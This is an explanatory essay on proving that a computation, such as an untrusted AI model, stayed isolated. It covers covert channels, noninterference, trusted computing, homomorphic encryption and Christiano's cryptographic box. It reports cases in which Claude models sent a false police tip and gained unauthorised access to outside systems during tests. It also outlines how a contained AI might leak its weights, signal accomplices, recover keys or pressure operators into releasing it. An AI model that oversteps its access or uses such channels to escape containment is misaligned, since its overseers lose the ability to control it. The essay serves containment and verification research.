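# Physical and cryptographic guarantees that a computation stayed isolated

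## What it means for a computation to be isolated

A computation is isolated when the running program affects nothing outside its boundary except through outputs approved beforehand. The boundary may enclose one process on a laptop or a building full of machines. Computer scientists have studied isolation since the early 1970s, at first because people who ran other people's programs feared that those programs would leak their data. The same concern now applies to AI models that nobody yet trusts.

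A claim that a computation stayed isolated involves three parties. The program runs inside the boundary and may be hostile. The operator, whom many papers call the prover, runs the computer and makes the claim. The verifier is outside the boundary and wants to check it. As a test case, suppose an operator tells a verifier who was not there that an untrusted model ran for a week in a closed cluster (a group of linked computers with no outside connection), and that only one approved answer left.

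What counts as isolation became a more practical question in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions by the AI company's Claude models in tests and internal work, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case, on 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reported that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October; they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. They called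 the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Nobody had said that this test was isolated, and Anthropic had sent the model to live web pages on purpose. The important fact for the test case is that the operator took ten weeks to learn what its own program had done, even though it held the logs.

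A closer match is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from a month earlier. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and Anthropic found the incident when it scanned them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had therefore sincerely but wrongly believed for months that the tests were isolated, and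 everything the public knows about the incidents comes from the company's own records.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, was the first to state the problem clearly. A customer runs a service, a program somebody else wrote, on private data. The customer wants the service to do its job without passing anything about the data to the service's owner. Lampson noticed that a service that computes the wrong thing leaves wrong outputs, which the customer can use as evidence, while a service that leaks generally leaves no sign. Likewise, in the test case, a week in which the model leaked could look the same to everyone as a week in which it did not.

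Lampson listed the escape routes he could think of and sorted them into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places that the operating system maintains, where the service can write and some other program can read. A temporary file is an example.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner must get a copy, and the service can encode a little information in the amount.
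- Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". A service that alternates between heavy and light computing changes how fast everything else on the machine runs, and another program can notice.

Most people now use the last term more broadly, for any route that carries information out of a system but was not meant to carry information. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, includes file locks and power consumption among the examples. He also singles out timing channels, which convey information through when an event happens, regardless of its content.

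Lampson used the term total isolation for a rule that prevents leaks by forbidding a program to call any other program. He thought the rule quite impractical, because even reading a disk or getting processor time involves the operating system. Confinement therefore depends on trusting the operating system not to leak data or help other programs leak it, and any untrusted program that the confined program calls must be confined too. A trustworthy operating system must block, one by one, every channel through which data could leak. Lampson argued that this was possible, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

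### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines isolation as a property called noninterference. It models a computer as an abstract machine that is always in some state. Users, which can include running programs, issue commands, and each command may change the state. In each state, a user's output is everything the machine shows that user.

Let a history *w* be the list of commands so far, each with the name of the user who issued it. Let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after that history. Let purge(*G*, *w*) be the same history with every command from the group *G* struck out. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G′* if, for every history *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

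view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, purge(*G*, *w*)).

The equation means that the observer would see the same thing if everything the program did were deleted. It must hold for every possible history, including any that a hostile program could produce, so a single history that breaks it is enough to show interference.

A small example has an untrusted program A, a harmless logging program B, and an observer. A cannot send the observer messages or write to any file the observer reads. The machine has one free block of disk space. A's only command, "take", occupies the block if it is free. B's only command, "save", needs a free block. The observer sees only B's latest result, which is "saved" or "full". A second machine, for comparison, gives each program its own block that the other cannot touch.

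| History | One shared block: observer sees | A block each: observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| A takes, then B saves | full | saved |
| The same with A's command deleted: B saves | saved | saved |

On the first machine the two rows differ, so A interferes with the observer. A has sent one bit by choosing whether to take the block. On the second machine A's commands change only A's block, while the observer's view depends only on B's block. Deleting A's commands from any history therefore changes nothing the observer sees, which proves noninterference for this small machine.

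B worked correctly in both cases. It reported a full disk because the disk was full. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Looking for faulty components is therefore a poor way to find covert channels.

The example also shows that the definition is awkward, because noninterference compares what happened with something that did not happen. Suppose the observer writes down "saved". The safe machine could have produced that record, but so could the unsafe machine on a day when A left the block alone, so the observer cannot tell from the record which machine it was. The tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains that security properties are in general subtler than a ban on certain behaviours. In the test case, even a perfect recording of the week would not be enough, because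 the verifier would also have to know how the machine would have behaved if the model had acted differently.

Strict noninterference would also forbid the approved answer, since the answer affects the outside world. Goguen and Meseguer handle this with a policy they call channel control, which lets one group affect another only through a named set of commands. In the test case, the model may use the command that delivers the approved answer, but its other commands, even used together, must not interfere with anyone outside. The answer is still a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and channel control does not rule out that a model could hide a message in the answer's wording.

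Goguen and Meseguer state a further limit: their output function covers only what the system gives to its users. They presume that people can also learn things in ways outside the system, but they don't describe those ways. The model therefore omits heat, radio emissions, power draw and the time at which an output appears, unless somebody writes them into the outputs. A proof of noninterference also applies only to a description of a machine. As Goguen and Meseguer point out, someone must still check that the actual code matches the description. The hardware needs the same check.

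### Why a bound is more realistic than zero

Covert channels mostly come from sharing. Programs on one machine share its processor, memory, disks and power supply, and any resource is a possible channel if one program's use of it affects how it behaves for another. In the example, the fix was to stop sharing the disk. Doing the same for every resource would require giving each program its own computer, and even separate computers may share a power line or a room.

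Lampson observed that a program can reliably send a message through any effect it has on the system's performance, however slight, because a suitable code can overcome the noise. A smaller effect only makes the message take longer. To close the channel completely, the customer has to fix in advance everything that others could observe, such as how long the program runs and how often it uses the disk. The operating system then has to force the program into that pattern by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson thought this was conceptually straightforward but possibly inefficient. For a customer who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting the channel's capacity, the greatest rate at which information can pass through it.

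Engineers usually express capacity in bits per second. If program A in the example could repeat its trick once a second for the whole week of the test case, it would send 604,800 bits, or about 76 kilobytes, enough for a plain text of some 12,000 words. At one bit an hour it would send 168 bits, which is too little for a paragraph but enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The time at which the approved answer appears can also carry information. If the model is free to finish in any second of the week, its choice of second can convey about 19 bits. The operator can remove that channel by releasing the answer at a time fixed beforehand.

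Whether a bound on leakage is strict enough depends on what the verifier is worried about. A bound of one bit per second is very good protection against a model copying out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a single gigabyte would take about 250 years. But it would not stop the model from signalling an accomplice who is waiting for the word to act, because that takes only one bit.

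### Two directions of isolation

Lampson briefly mentioned a second problem but put it aside. A service that is a trade secret or holds private data of its own needs protection from the customer. People use "isolation" for both problems, which causes much confusion. One is to keep the host (the computer and whoever controls it) from reading the program. The other, containment, is to keep the program from affecting the world.

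Commercial confidential computing is a product of the first kind. Cloud companies sell it to customers who want to run programs on rented machines without letting the company see their data. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that the chip shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

Suppose a hospital rents such a server and runs a diagnostic model on it with an ordinary network connection. If the shield works, the cloud company cannot read the patients' records, so the computation has confidentiality. It lacks containment, because the shield does not stop the model from sending messages to anyone the network reaches. Now suppose the same model runs on an old desktop computer in a locked room, with no network and nothing else to carry a signal out (a good air gap). The model is contained because it cannot reach anyone outside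 the room, but it lacks confidentiality because whoever sits at the keyboard can read all of its memory.

Confidential computing and containment are easily confused because both aim to stop information from getting out, but they assume different adversaries. In confidential computing, the program is trusted not to leak its secrets, so the chip only has to stop the host from reading them. In containment, the program itself may send information out. Protection from the host can make containment harder to check, because it also hides the program's behaviour from the operator.

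Containment also does not limit what goes in. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users "invisible" if it does not interfere with anyone else, because such users can see without being seen. They call a group "isolated" only if no information flows in either direction. The test case requires less than that, since the operator may load a whole library into the cluster before the week begins, as long as only the approved answer comes out.

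### Some cryptographic terms

Many of the methods for convincing a verifier rest on four tools from cryptography.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long, that anyone can compute. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash, so a verifier who holds the hash of a model can recognise that exact model later.

A *public key* and a *secret key* are a matched pair of numbers. The owner publishes only the public key, and nobody knows a feasible way to work out the secret key from it.

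A *digital signature* is a value that the owner computes from a message and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check it, and the check fails if the message has changed.

A *commitment* is a value that the operator publishes to fix a piece of data without revealing it. The operator can later open the commitment to show what the data was, but cannot substitute different data.

In the test case, the operator might commit to the model before the week starts, publish a hash of the approved answer, and sign a statement that nothing else left. The verifier could then be sure who made the statement and that nobody had altered it, but not that it was true. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic could have signed, in good faith, a false statement that its January security tests had no internet access, and the signature would have passed every check.

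## Evidence an outsider can check, and assurance that rests on trust

The verifier in the test case might have two kinds of reason to believe the operator. The first is verifiable evidence, which the verifier can check without trusting the operator or the maker of the equipment. The second is assurance, which depends on trusting an implementation, a maker or an operator.

If the operator publishes a hash of the model before the week starts, the verifier can later use its own computer to check the model file against that hash. A match is verifiable evidence because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. A testing laboratory's certificate for the cluster's firewall is assurance, because its value depends on the laboratory's competence and on the operator having installed the firewall the laboratory tested.

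Security engineers often use "assurance" more broadly. One definition in *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, is "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, which would cover both evidence an outsider can check and assurance that rests on trust. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, calls assurance an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way. The estimate can draw on who developed the system, how they developed it, and statistics on bugs and breaches. Those are sensible grounds for buying a product, but a suspicious verifier cannot use them to establish what happened in one building in one week. A practical way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine that the operator and the maker have conspired to deceive the verifier, since only the evidence would keep its value in that case.

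### The trusted computing base and the root of trust

In computer security, having to trust something is a weakness. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Anderson's book, defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. For example, an official who sells secrets is trusted but not trustworthy.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST, in *trusted computing base (TCB)*, describes it as all of a system's protection mechanisms. Designers try to keep it small. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of a signed message fetched from an untrusted place. The reader can still be sure who signed it, so the storage and the network are outside the trusted computing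 base.

The size of the base depends on the claim. For "the operator signed this answer", it is little more than the signature-checking software and the keys. For "nothing else left the cluster", it may include every processor, network card and power supply, because any of them might carry a signal. The staff matter too, because even a cluster with excellent hardware is not isolated if a technician can walk out with a disk. In his chapter, Anderson warns that "system" can mean a single product or the product together with everyone who uses it, and that vendors mostly mean the product.

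A computer starts in stages. The processor runs the firmware, which is low-level software stored in the machine, and the firmware loads the operating system. Each stage can check the next one's signature before running it, but no earlier stage checks the first. That first component of the trusted computing base is the root of trust. mjg59's blog post *Roots of Trust are difficult* (2023) defines it as the thing that has to be trustworthy if anything else on the computer is to be. According to an international standard reproduced in the Estonian glossary AKIT's entry *root of trust*, the component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

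Firmware's own report that it is trustworthy is not useful evidence, as mjg59 points out, because malicious firmware would report the same thing. The usual remedy is a separate component, the root of trust, that stores a hash of each boot stage before the stage runs and later signs the list of hashes. If somebody else built that component, the verifier has to trust it and its maker, so the assurance rests on trust even when the verifier can check the signature. In 2023, mjg59 concluded that many platforms had no way to prove that they had started the expected code.

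### Why reading the source code is not enough

A verifier might ask to read the source code, the text that programmers write, for all the software in the cluster. A program called a compiler usually translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor carries out, before the software can run.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiled program can differ from its source without leaving any trace in the source. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source. The source for the compiler and the login program was now clean, but the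 password still worked. Thompson later mailed the code to the programmer Russ Cox, who posted an annotated copy in October 2023, according to a message that Garcia (2023) quotes in *trusting trust code*.

Thompson chose the compiler only as an example. Any program that handles other programs could be tampered with in the same way, and he expected the tampering to be harder to find at lower levels, down to processor microcode. Reading source code is still a good way to find unintentional mistakes, but it only shows what a program would do if it were compiled and run correctly. Cox remarks in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) that "approximately no one" checks whether the binaries of even open-source systems match their source.

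Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes such a check for compilers. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final output matches the suspect binary bit for bit, the source accurately represents the binary. A correspondent objected that this needs either a trusted compiler or two compilers that do not share a compromise. Wheeler replied in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson* (2023) that his dissertation explains how to obtain such compilers. It is much easier to accept that nobody tampered with two unrelated compilers in the same way than to trust one blindly.

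The hardware is harder to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip. Techniques that might do so would destroy the chip.

### The argument that nothing left

To conclude that only the approved answer left the cluster, a verifier needs four premises:

1. The verifier knows every exit, meaning every route by which the program could affect anything outside.
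2. Throughout the week, the operator either blocked each exit or recorded everything that passed through it.
3. The record is authentic.
4. Nothing in the record carries a hidden message, and that includes the approved answer.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but the model could have leaked if any one is false. In Anthropic's security tests, the blocking failed because a configuration error had left internet access open, even though everyone knew the internet was an exit.

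*What Is Security Engineering?* says that academic work on security protocols defines authenticity as integrity plus freshness. An unaltered recording from last March has integrity, but it can't show whether a computation stayed isolated this week. The record must also be complete, because isolation could have failed during a missing minute.

The most dependable protection against hidden messages is a small output. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, plus whatever its timing conveys, however capable the model is. A ten-page answer can hide far more, and a reader who notices nothing odd in it has not shown that it contains no hidden message. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to protecting a developer's secrets. It suggests that an AI developer could let an outsider run secret tests on its model if the tests output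 only "pass" or "fail", because that leaves little room to extract the developer's secrets.

The premise that the verifier knows every exit is the hardest to support, because an inspector can examine the known exits but can't directly observe that there are no others. Harack and colleagues describe the same asymmetry between states. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, while proving that it lacks one may take a lot of varied evidence. They write that verifiers in practice start from what the other side declares, look separately for omissions, and account for an input whose total is known, such as computing power.

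A verifier of isolation can copy the first two methods by asking for a list of every cable and then searching for unlisted ones. Accounting for computing power helps less. If the verifier could show that the chips spent 99% of their time on approved work, there would be little room for a hidden training run, but sending out a 128-bit key would take a tiny part of the remaining 1%. Lampson's doubt that anyone could rigorously list the covert channels of a complex system therefore still applies.

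### When whatever left carried no information

There is another route, which does not require a list of exits. The operator may be able to show that whatever left, apart from the approved answer, carried no information about the program or its data. For any two programs *A* and *B*, this means

P(what leaves | *A* ran) = P(what leaves | *B* ran),

where P is the probability of each possible thing that an outsider might observe, including its timing. If the two sides are always equal, an outsider who sees everything still has no clue which program ran.

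Suppose someone holds a secret bit and flips a fair coin in private. On heads they give a machine the bit, and on tails they give it the opposite bit. The machine receives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever the secret is. Even if the machine sent its bit out through the network, the power line and a channel nobody has thought of, an outsider who caught all three signals would learn nothing about the secret.

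The guarantee now depends on the coin flips. Anyone who learns the results can undo the disguise, so the verifier needs grounds to believe that the flips were random, that nobody reused them, and that the results stayed private. The last is another claim that no information got out, but a smaller one, because it concerns a short secret in one place instead of a whole cluster.

### What a claim can rest on

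A claim of isolation can have several foundations, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Foundation | How the claim could still fail |
|---|---|
| A theorem with no computational assumption | The real machine differs from the one in the theorem |
| A computational assumption | The same, or somebody finds a feasible way to solve the mathematical problem |
| A physical law plus an inspected set-up | The inspector missed something, or somebody changed the set-up later |
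| A maker's secret key | The key leaks, the chip has a flaw, or the maker signs something false |
| The operator's word | The operator lies or is mistaken |

Anyone can check the proof of a theorem. If the theorem needs no computational assumption, the result holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, which is called information-theoretic security. A computational assumption is also public, so any mathematician can try to refute it, but one who succeeds might keep quiet. In the third row, the law is hardly in doubt, but the inspection is weaker because it depends on what particular people noticed on a particular day. The inspectors can be the verifier's own people, so the top three foundations can all support verifiable evidence. A maker's key is a secret that someone else holds, and the verifier may never learn that it has leaked, so it can support only assurance, like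 the operator's word.

A high rank does not by itself make a claim useful. As with noninterference, a theorem covers only a description of a machine, so applying it to a real machine means assuming that the description fits. In the coin example, the theorem requires a fair coin. If the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, the proof is still valid but does not apply to that coin, and an outsider who sees the disguised bit can guess the secret correctly 60% of the time. Lampson and colleagues say that their theory covers everything in their system except the encrypted channels and each machine's hardware and operating system, which they assume are trusted. Verifiers usually have to support such assumptions with inspection or a maker's word, so few real systems rely only on evidence from the top row.

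The whole argument is also only as strong as its weakest premise because, as Baker and colleagues explain, a cheat will attack wherever the chance of getting caught is lowest. But independent arguments for the same conclusion reinforce one another. If two methods each miss one leak in three, and their failures are unrelated, only one leak in nine will escape both.

### Three weak offers in the test case

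In the test case, the verifier has the approved answer, its own computers and whatever evidence the operator offers. The easiest evidence for the operator to provide is logs, a signed statement and a visit.

The operator's own logs help an honest operator find its mistakes, but they cover only the exits that somebody thought to log. The operator could also have edited them, and so could the model if it gained control of the machine that kept them. Publishing a hash of each day's logs would expose edits made after publication, but not entries that were false from the start.

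An operator's signed statement that a computation stayed isolated adds very little, since the signature proves only who made the claim. It is useful mainly if a leak is discovered later, because the operator cannot then easily deny making it.

An inspection visit is better because the verifier sees the cluster for itself, but finding no outside cable is evidence only about the moment of the visit. If somebody connects a cable for one hour in a week, a single visit at a random moment that week has a 1 in 168 chance of catching it, and daily visits at random moments have about a 4% chance. An ordinary gigabit link could carry 450 gigabytes in that hour.

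The visit can show that the computation is isolated at that moment, but the operator claims that it stayed isolated all week. Since nobody can inspect the week after it has passed, the verifier needs something that was there throughout, such as a tap on the network cable, or something that would reveal a change between two visits, such as a seal. This is why Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Even perfect monitoring of the known exits cannot show whether there were others.

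### Why rival states need evidence and a customer may not

How strict a verifier has to be depends on who might deceive it and what a mistake would cost. Baker and colleagues set a demanding standard for agreements between states: verification should work even against a state determined to hide its violations. They divide the task into four goals:

- to confirm that each declared use of AI computing power took place as described;
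- to confirm that the declared uses obey the rules;
- to confirm that known data centres have no large undeclared uses;
- to confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

The last two are claims that something does not exist, so they have the same difficulty as the claim that a cluster has no unknown exits.

Harack and colleagues want states to be able to tell whether others are keeping an agreement without exposing their own secrets. Ideally, a computer's owner could keep everything on it private and still show that every computation followed the rules. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

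Both teams are mainly concerned with which computations took place, not whether they were contained. Baker and colleagues also focus on thousands of chips running for months, whereas a harmful leak can be tiny. They suggest that chip features and network taps might also show that an advanced model "remains highly contained". They expect less from interviews with staff, because few people need to be involved, and from power sensors, because small uses could fall within the margin of error.

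Rival states need evidence they can check for themselves, because each has to assume that the other will cheat if it can get away with it. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides gain from cooperating but each fears being the only one to do so. States agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention only after decades, once they had solved the problem of verification. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Even strict verification leaves some doubt. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about a missile treaty that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

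A company that rents a cloud server mainly wants to keep its data from the cloud provider, and a signed report from the chip lets it rely on the chip's maker instead. The maker has a reputation to protect and little interest in the customer's files, and the customer may be able to sue if something goes wrong. The same report is worth far less to a state if the chip's maker is based in a rival country, because the rival government might be able to make the maker sign whatever it wants.

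## Running an untrusted program under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on data without decrypting it, so a computer can run a program while the program's instructions, memory and results all stay encrypted. People mostly want this for confidentiality, because a customer can then rent a computer whose owner can't read the program or its data. But it may also contain an untrusted program. If nobody can tell from the computer's behaviour what the program is doing, the program can't use the computer to send a message.

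Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* traces the idea of fully homomorphic encryption to 1978, when three cryptographers proposed it but could not find a secure way to do it. Gentry published the first secure scheme in 2009.

### Computing on encrypted bits

A version that needs only school arithmetic comes from van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, the key holder picks a small random number *r* and a large random number *q*, and computes

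*c* = *m* + 2*r* + *pq*.

To decrypt *c*, the key holder takes the remainder after dividing by *p* and checks whether it is even or odd:

*m* = (*c* mod *p*) mod 2.

This works because removing the multiple of *p* leaves *m* + 2*r*, and 2*r* is always even. The remainder is called the noise. Here is an example with *p* = 101:

| | Encrypted number | Noise | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit 1, with *r* = 3 and *q* = 7 | 714 | 7 | 1 |
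| The bit 1, with *r* = 2 and *q* = 5 | 510 | 5 | 1 |
| Their sum | 1,224 | 12 | 0 |
| Their product | 364,140 | 35 | 1 |

Whoever does the adding and multiplying does not need to know that *p* is 101. The sum decrypts to 0 because decryption keeps only whether the result is odd or even, and 1 + 1 is even. Adding and multiplying bits is enough to imitate the logic gates in a processor. For instance, multiplying two bits gives AND, and adding 1 to a bit gives NOT. Any computation that runs for a limited time can be built from such gates.

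One multiplication increased the noise from 7 and 5 to 35, and decryption is reliable only while the noise is below half of *p*, which is about 50 here. Multiplying the product by a third encrypted 1, the number 407 (*r* = 1, *q* = 4), whose noise is 3, would raise the noise to 35 × 3 = 105. That is more than *p* (101), so the division leaves a remainder of 4. The result decrypts to 0, although 1 × 1 × 1 is 1.

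These numbers are far too small to be secure, since an attacker could try every possible *p*. In the proportions Gentry gives as an example, 100 bits of noise would go with a *p* of 10,000 bits and a *q* of ten billion bits. The noise also protects the key. Without it, the first two encrypted numbers would be 707 and 505, and Euclid's algorithm would quickly find their greatest common divisor, 101. With noise, an attacker has only near-multiples of *p*, and nobody knows a fast way to find a large *p* from those. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that anyone who could efficiently break their basic scheme could also solve this problem.

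To let other people encrypt, the key holder publishes a long list of encryptions of 0. Anyone can then encrypt a bit by adding together the bit, a random selection from the list, and a little extra noise.

The random choices give each bit a huge number of possible encryptions. Both 714 and 510 encrypt 1, while 715 (*r* = 4, *q* = 7) encrypts 0. Cryptographers test a scheme by supposing that an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which one it was. The scheme has semantic security if no feasible method lets the attacker do noticeably better than guessing at random. As Gentry explains, a scheme with only one encryption per message always fails this test, because the attacker can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the encryption it received.

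### Resetting the noise

A program may need billions of multiplications, and the noise would ruin the result long before the end. Gentry's solution is a procedure called bootstrapping, which replaces a noisy encryption of a bit with a fresher encryption of the same bit, without revealing the bit to the computer doing the work. It goes like this:

1. The computer has a noisy number that encrypts *m* under a first key.
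2. The key holder has published the first secret key in encrypted form, under a second key.
3. The computer encrypts the noisy number again, bit by bit, under the second key. The bit *m* now has two layers of encryption.
4. The computer carries out the decryption procedure for the first key as a computation on encrypted data. This removes the inner layer and leaves *m* encrypted under the second key only.

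Decrypting removes the old noise. The computation in the last step adds new noise, but always about the same amount. If that amount is small enough to allow one more addition or multiplication, the computer can do one operation, reset the noise, and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller who makes her workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes so that they can't steal the gold. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the first box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks it there, and continues with fresh gloves. This fails if unlocking the inner box takes longer than a minute. The plain integer scheme has roughly this problem, because dividing by *p* takes too many multiplications. Van Dijk and colleagues fixed it by publishing a hint about *p* that makes decryption simpler. Their fix requires a second computational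 assumption, that nobody can feasibly recover the key from the hint.

Each reset can use a new key, or the key holder can publish a single secret key encrypted under the matching public key. Gentry knew of no attack that the second option makes possible, but says that it is typically hard to prove safe. In either case, the computer that runs the untrusted program also stores an encrypted copy of a secret key, which is harmless only as long as the encryption is sound.

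### Running a whole program

The program can be encrypted too. The operator treats it as data for an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. The computer runs the interpreter unencrypted, while the program it interprets stays encrypted.

A computer running a program under homomorphic encryption has to perform the same operations whatever the encrypted data contains. In Gentry's example of a search through encrypted files, skipping the second half of the files would reveal that they were irrelevant, so the computer has to process all of them. The size of the output must also be fixed beforehand, and the computation cuts or pads the real result to fit.

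Homomorphic encryption therefore automatically imposes the kind of fixed pattern of activity that Lampson suggested, and it is very slow. *FHE Can't Save Us* puts the slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, so the week of computing in the test case would take at least 19 years on the same hardware.

In return, the timing channels disappear. A program can't signal by finishing early or varying its workload, because the computer does the same work even if the program inside has stopped.

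### Christiano's box

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using all this to contain an AI. Paul Christiano, who has since become known for his work on AI safety, described himself at the time as a cryptographer and not an AI researcher. He imagined that somebody had designed an extremely capable AI that might be hostile. The AI might still be able to design a "certifiably friendly" successor, meaning one that an automatic test could confirm to be safe. He wanted a way to ask for the successor without giving the first AI any other influence on the world. The procedure has six steps:

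1. The operator encrypts the AI, along with all the data it may need.
2. A computer runs the encrypted AI for a limited time. Anything the AI outputs is encrypted too.
3. The operator stops the AI and deletes it, keeping only the encrypted output.
4. The computer runs the test on the output, still under encryption. This produces one encrypted bit, which means either "pass" or "fail".
5. The operator decrypts that bit and nothing else.
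6. If the bit means "fail", the operator decrypts nothing more. If it means "pass", the computer runs the successor under encryption and the operator decrypts only what the successor outputs.

The method also works for simpler requests. If the operator wants the proof of a theorem, the test is a proof checker, and the last step is to decrypt the proof.

Running the test under encryption is safer than decrypting the output first, because a hostile output might exploit a bug in the testing program and take control of the computer that runs it. Under encryption, such an attack could only make the test give the wrong bit.

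One commenter thought the encryption was pointless and that an ordinary sealed-off program, with its memory wiped afterwards, would be enough. Christiano replied that he wanted to deal with every possible channel at once, so that nobody could say "there will always be something you haven't thought of".

### Why a leak would break the encryption

Christiano's argument is a reduction, the standard form of proof in cryptography. It shows that anyone who could do one thing (detect what the program is doing) could also do another that is supposed to be infeasible (break the encryption). Spelled out, it goes as follows:

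1. The computer holds only the encrypted program and public information.
2. So everything the computer does to its surroundings, including its heat and radio emissions, comes from processing numbers that anyone else could process in the same way.
3. Suppose the program had a detectable effect. Somebody could then observe the surroundings and tell that this program was running, and not a harmless one of the same length.
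4. That person could tell two encryptions apart without the key, by running an unknown one on the same kind of computer and looking for the effect.
5. If the encryption has semantic security, no feasible method can do that.

Therefore the program has no detectable effect until somebody uses the secret key.

Christiano's conclusion is close to noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer asked whether an observer would see the same thing if the program's commands were deleted, while Christiano compares the program with a harmless one. The computer still gets warm, but no one can feasibly determine which program is running by measuring the heat. The same applies to disasters, because if the untrusted program could cause a power cut that the harmless one would not, an observer could tell from the power cut which program was running.

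This result covers even exits that nobody has thought of. It holds even if the computer has a hidden radio or a flaw in its processor, as long as the key is elsewhere. A verifier who accepts the premises therefore doesn't need a complete list of exits, which Lampson doubted anyone could write.

The argument does not cover how people might react to knowing what is in the box. A commenter suggested that the AI might simulate people and be able to make them suffer, and that an operator who guessed this might feel obliged to let the AI out. Christiano answered that an AI able to influence people without communicating would already be dangerous before anyone put it in a box. His answer seems right, but it does not remove the danger.

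### Keeping the key out of reach

Someone has to hold the secret key so that the result can be decrypted. The reduction allows the computer running the program to leak any amount of information, but it assumes that the computers that generate the key, encrypt the program and decrypt the result leak nothing. Those computers are the trusted computing base. They are much easier to protect than a whole cluster because they can be small and simple, and they never run the untrusted program in readable form.

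Christiano warned that computations with the key typically give off some radiation, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key if it had detailed enough sensor data. He suggested doing these computations on a quantum computer or, for the "fantastically paranoid", shredding the key. If the key were shredded, the last step would need a new cryptographic tool.

The random numbers used in encryption need protection as well. Another commenter suggested that an AI with the public key could encrypt random messages until it found one whose encrypted form would make sense to someone outside. Christiano replied that the AI could not predict how its own encrypted data would look, as long as the random numbers stayed secret. He recommended fresh randomness from a quantum source.

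After a "fail", the operator still has the encrypted output and the key, and could decrypt the output out of curiosity about what the AI tried to say. Christiano hoped that cryptographers could make a restricted key that decrypts only outputs that have passed the test, after which the operator would destroy the original key. He thought this was achievable but had no finished design. In a much later comment, he noted that there were now credible proposals for indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it was. He said this would be the more natural tool for the job, although even slower. He also said that the cryptography in his post was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

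### Trusting the mathematics

Semantic security rests on a computational assumption in every scheme described here, including Gentry's original one, which assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Several commenters found it absurd to rely on a human-designed code to contain a superintelligence, arguing that people break codes all the time and a superintelligence would be better at it.

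Christiano answered that cryptography does not depend on being confusing. If the underlying problem is infeasible, it is infeasible for everything in the physical universe, however intelligent. He wrote, "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right," though he listed several ways he could be wrong, for example about the hardness of the problem or the laws of physics.

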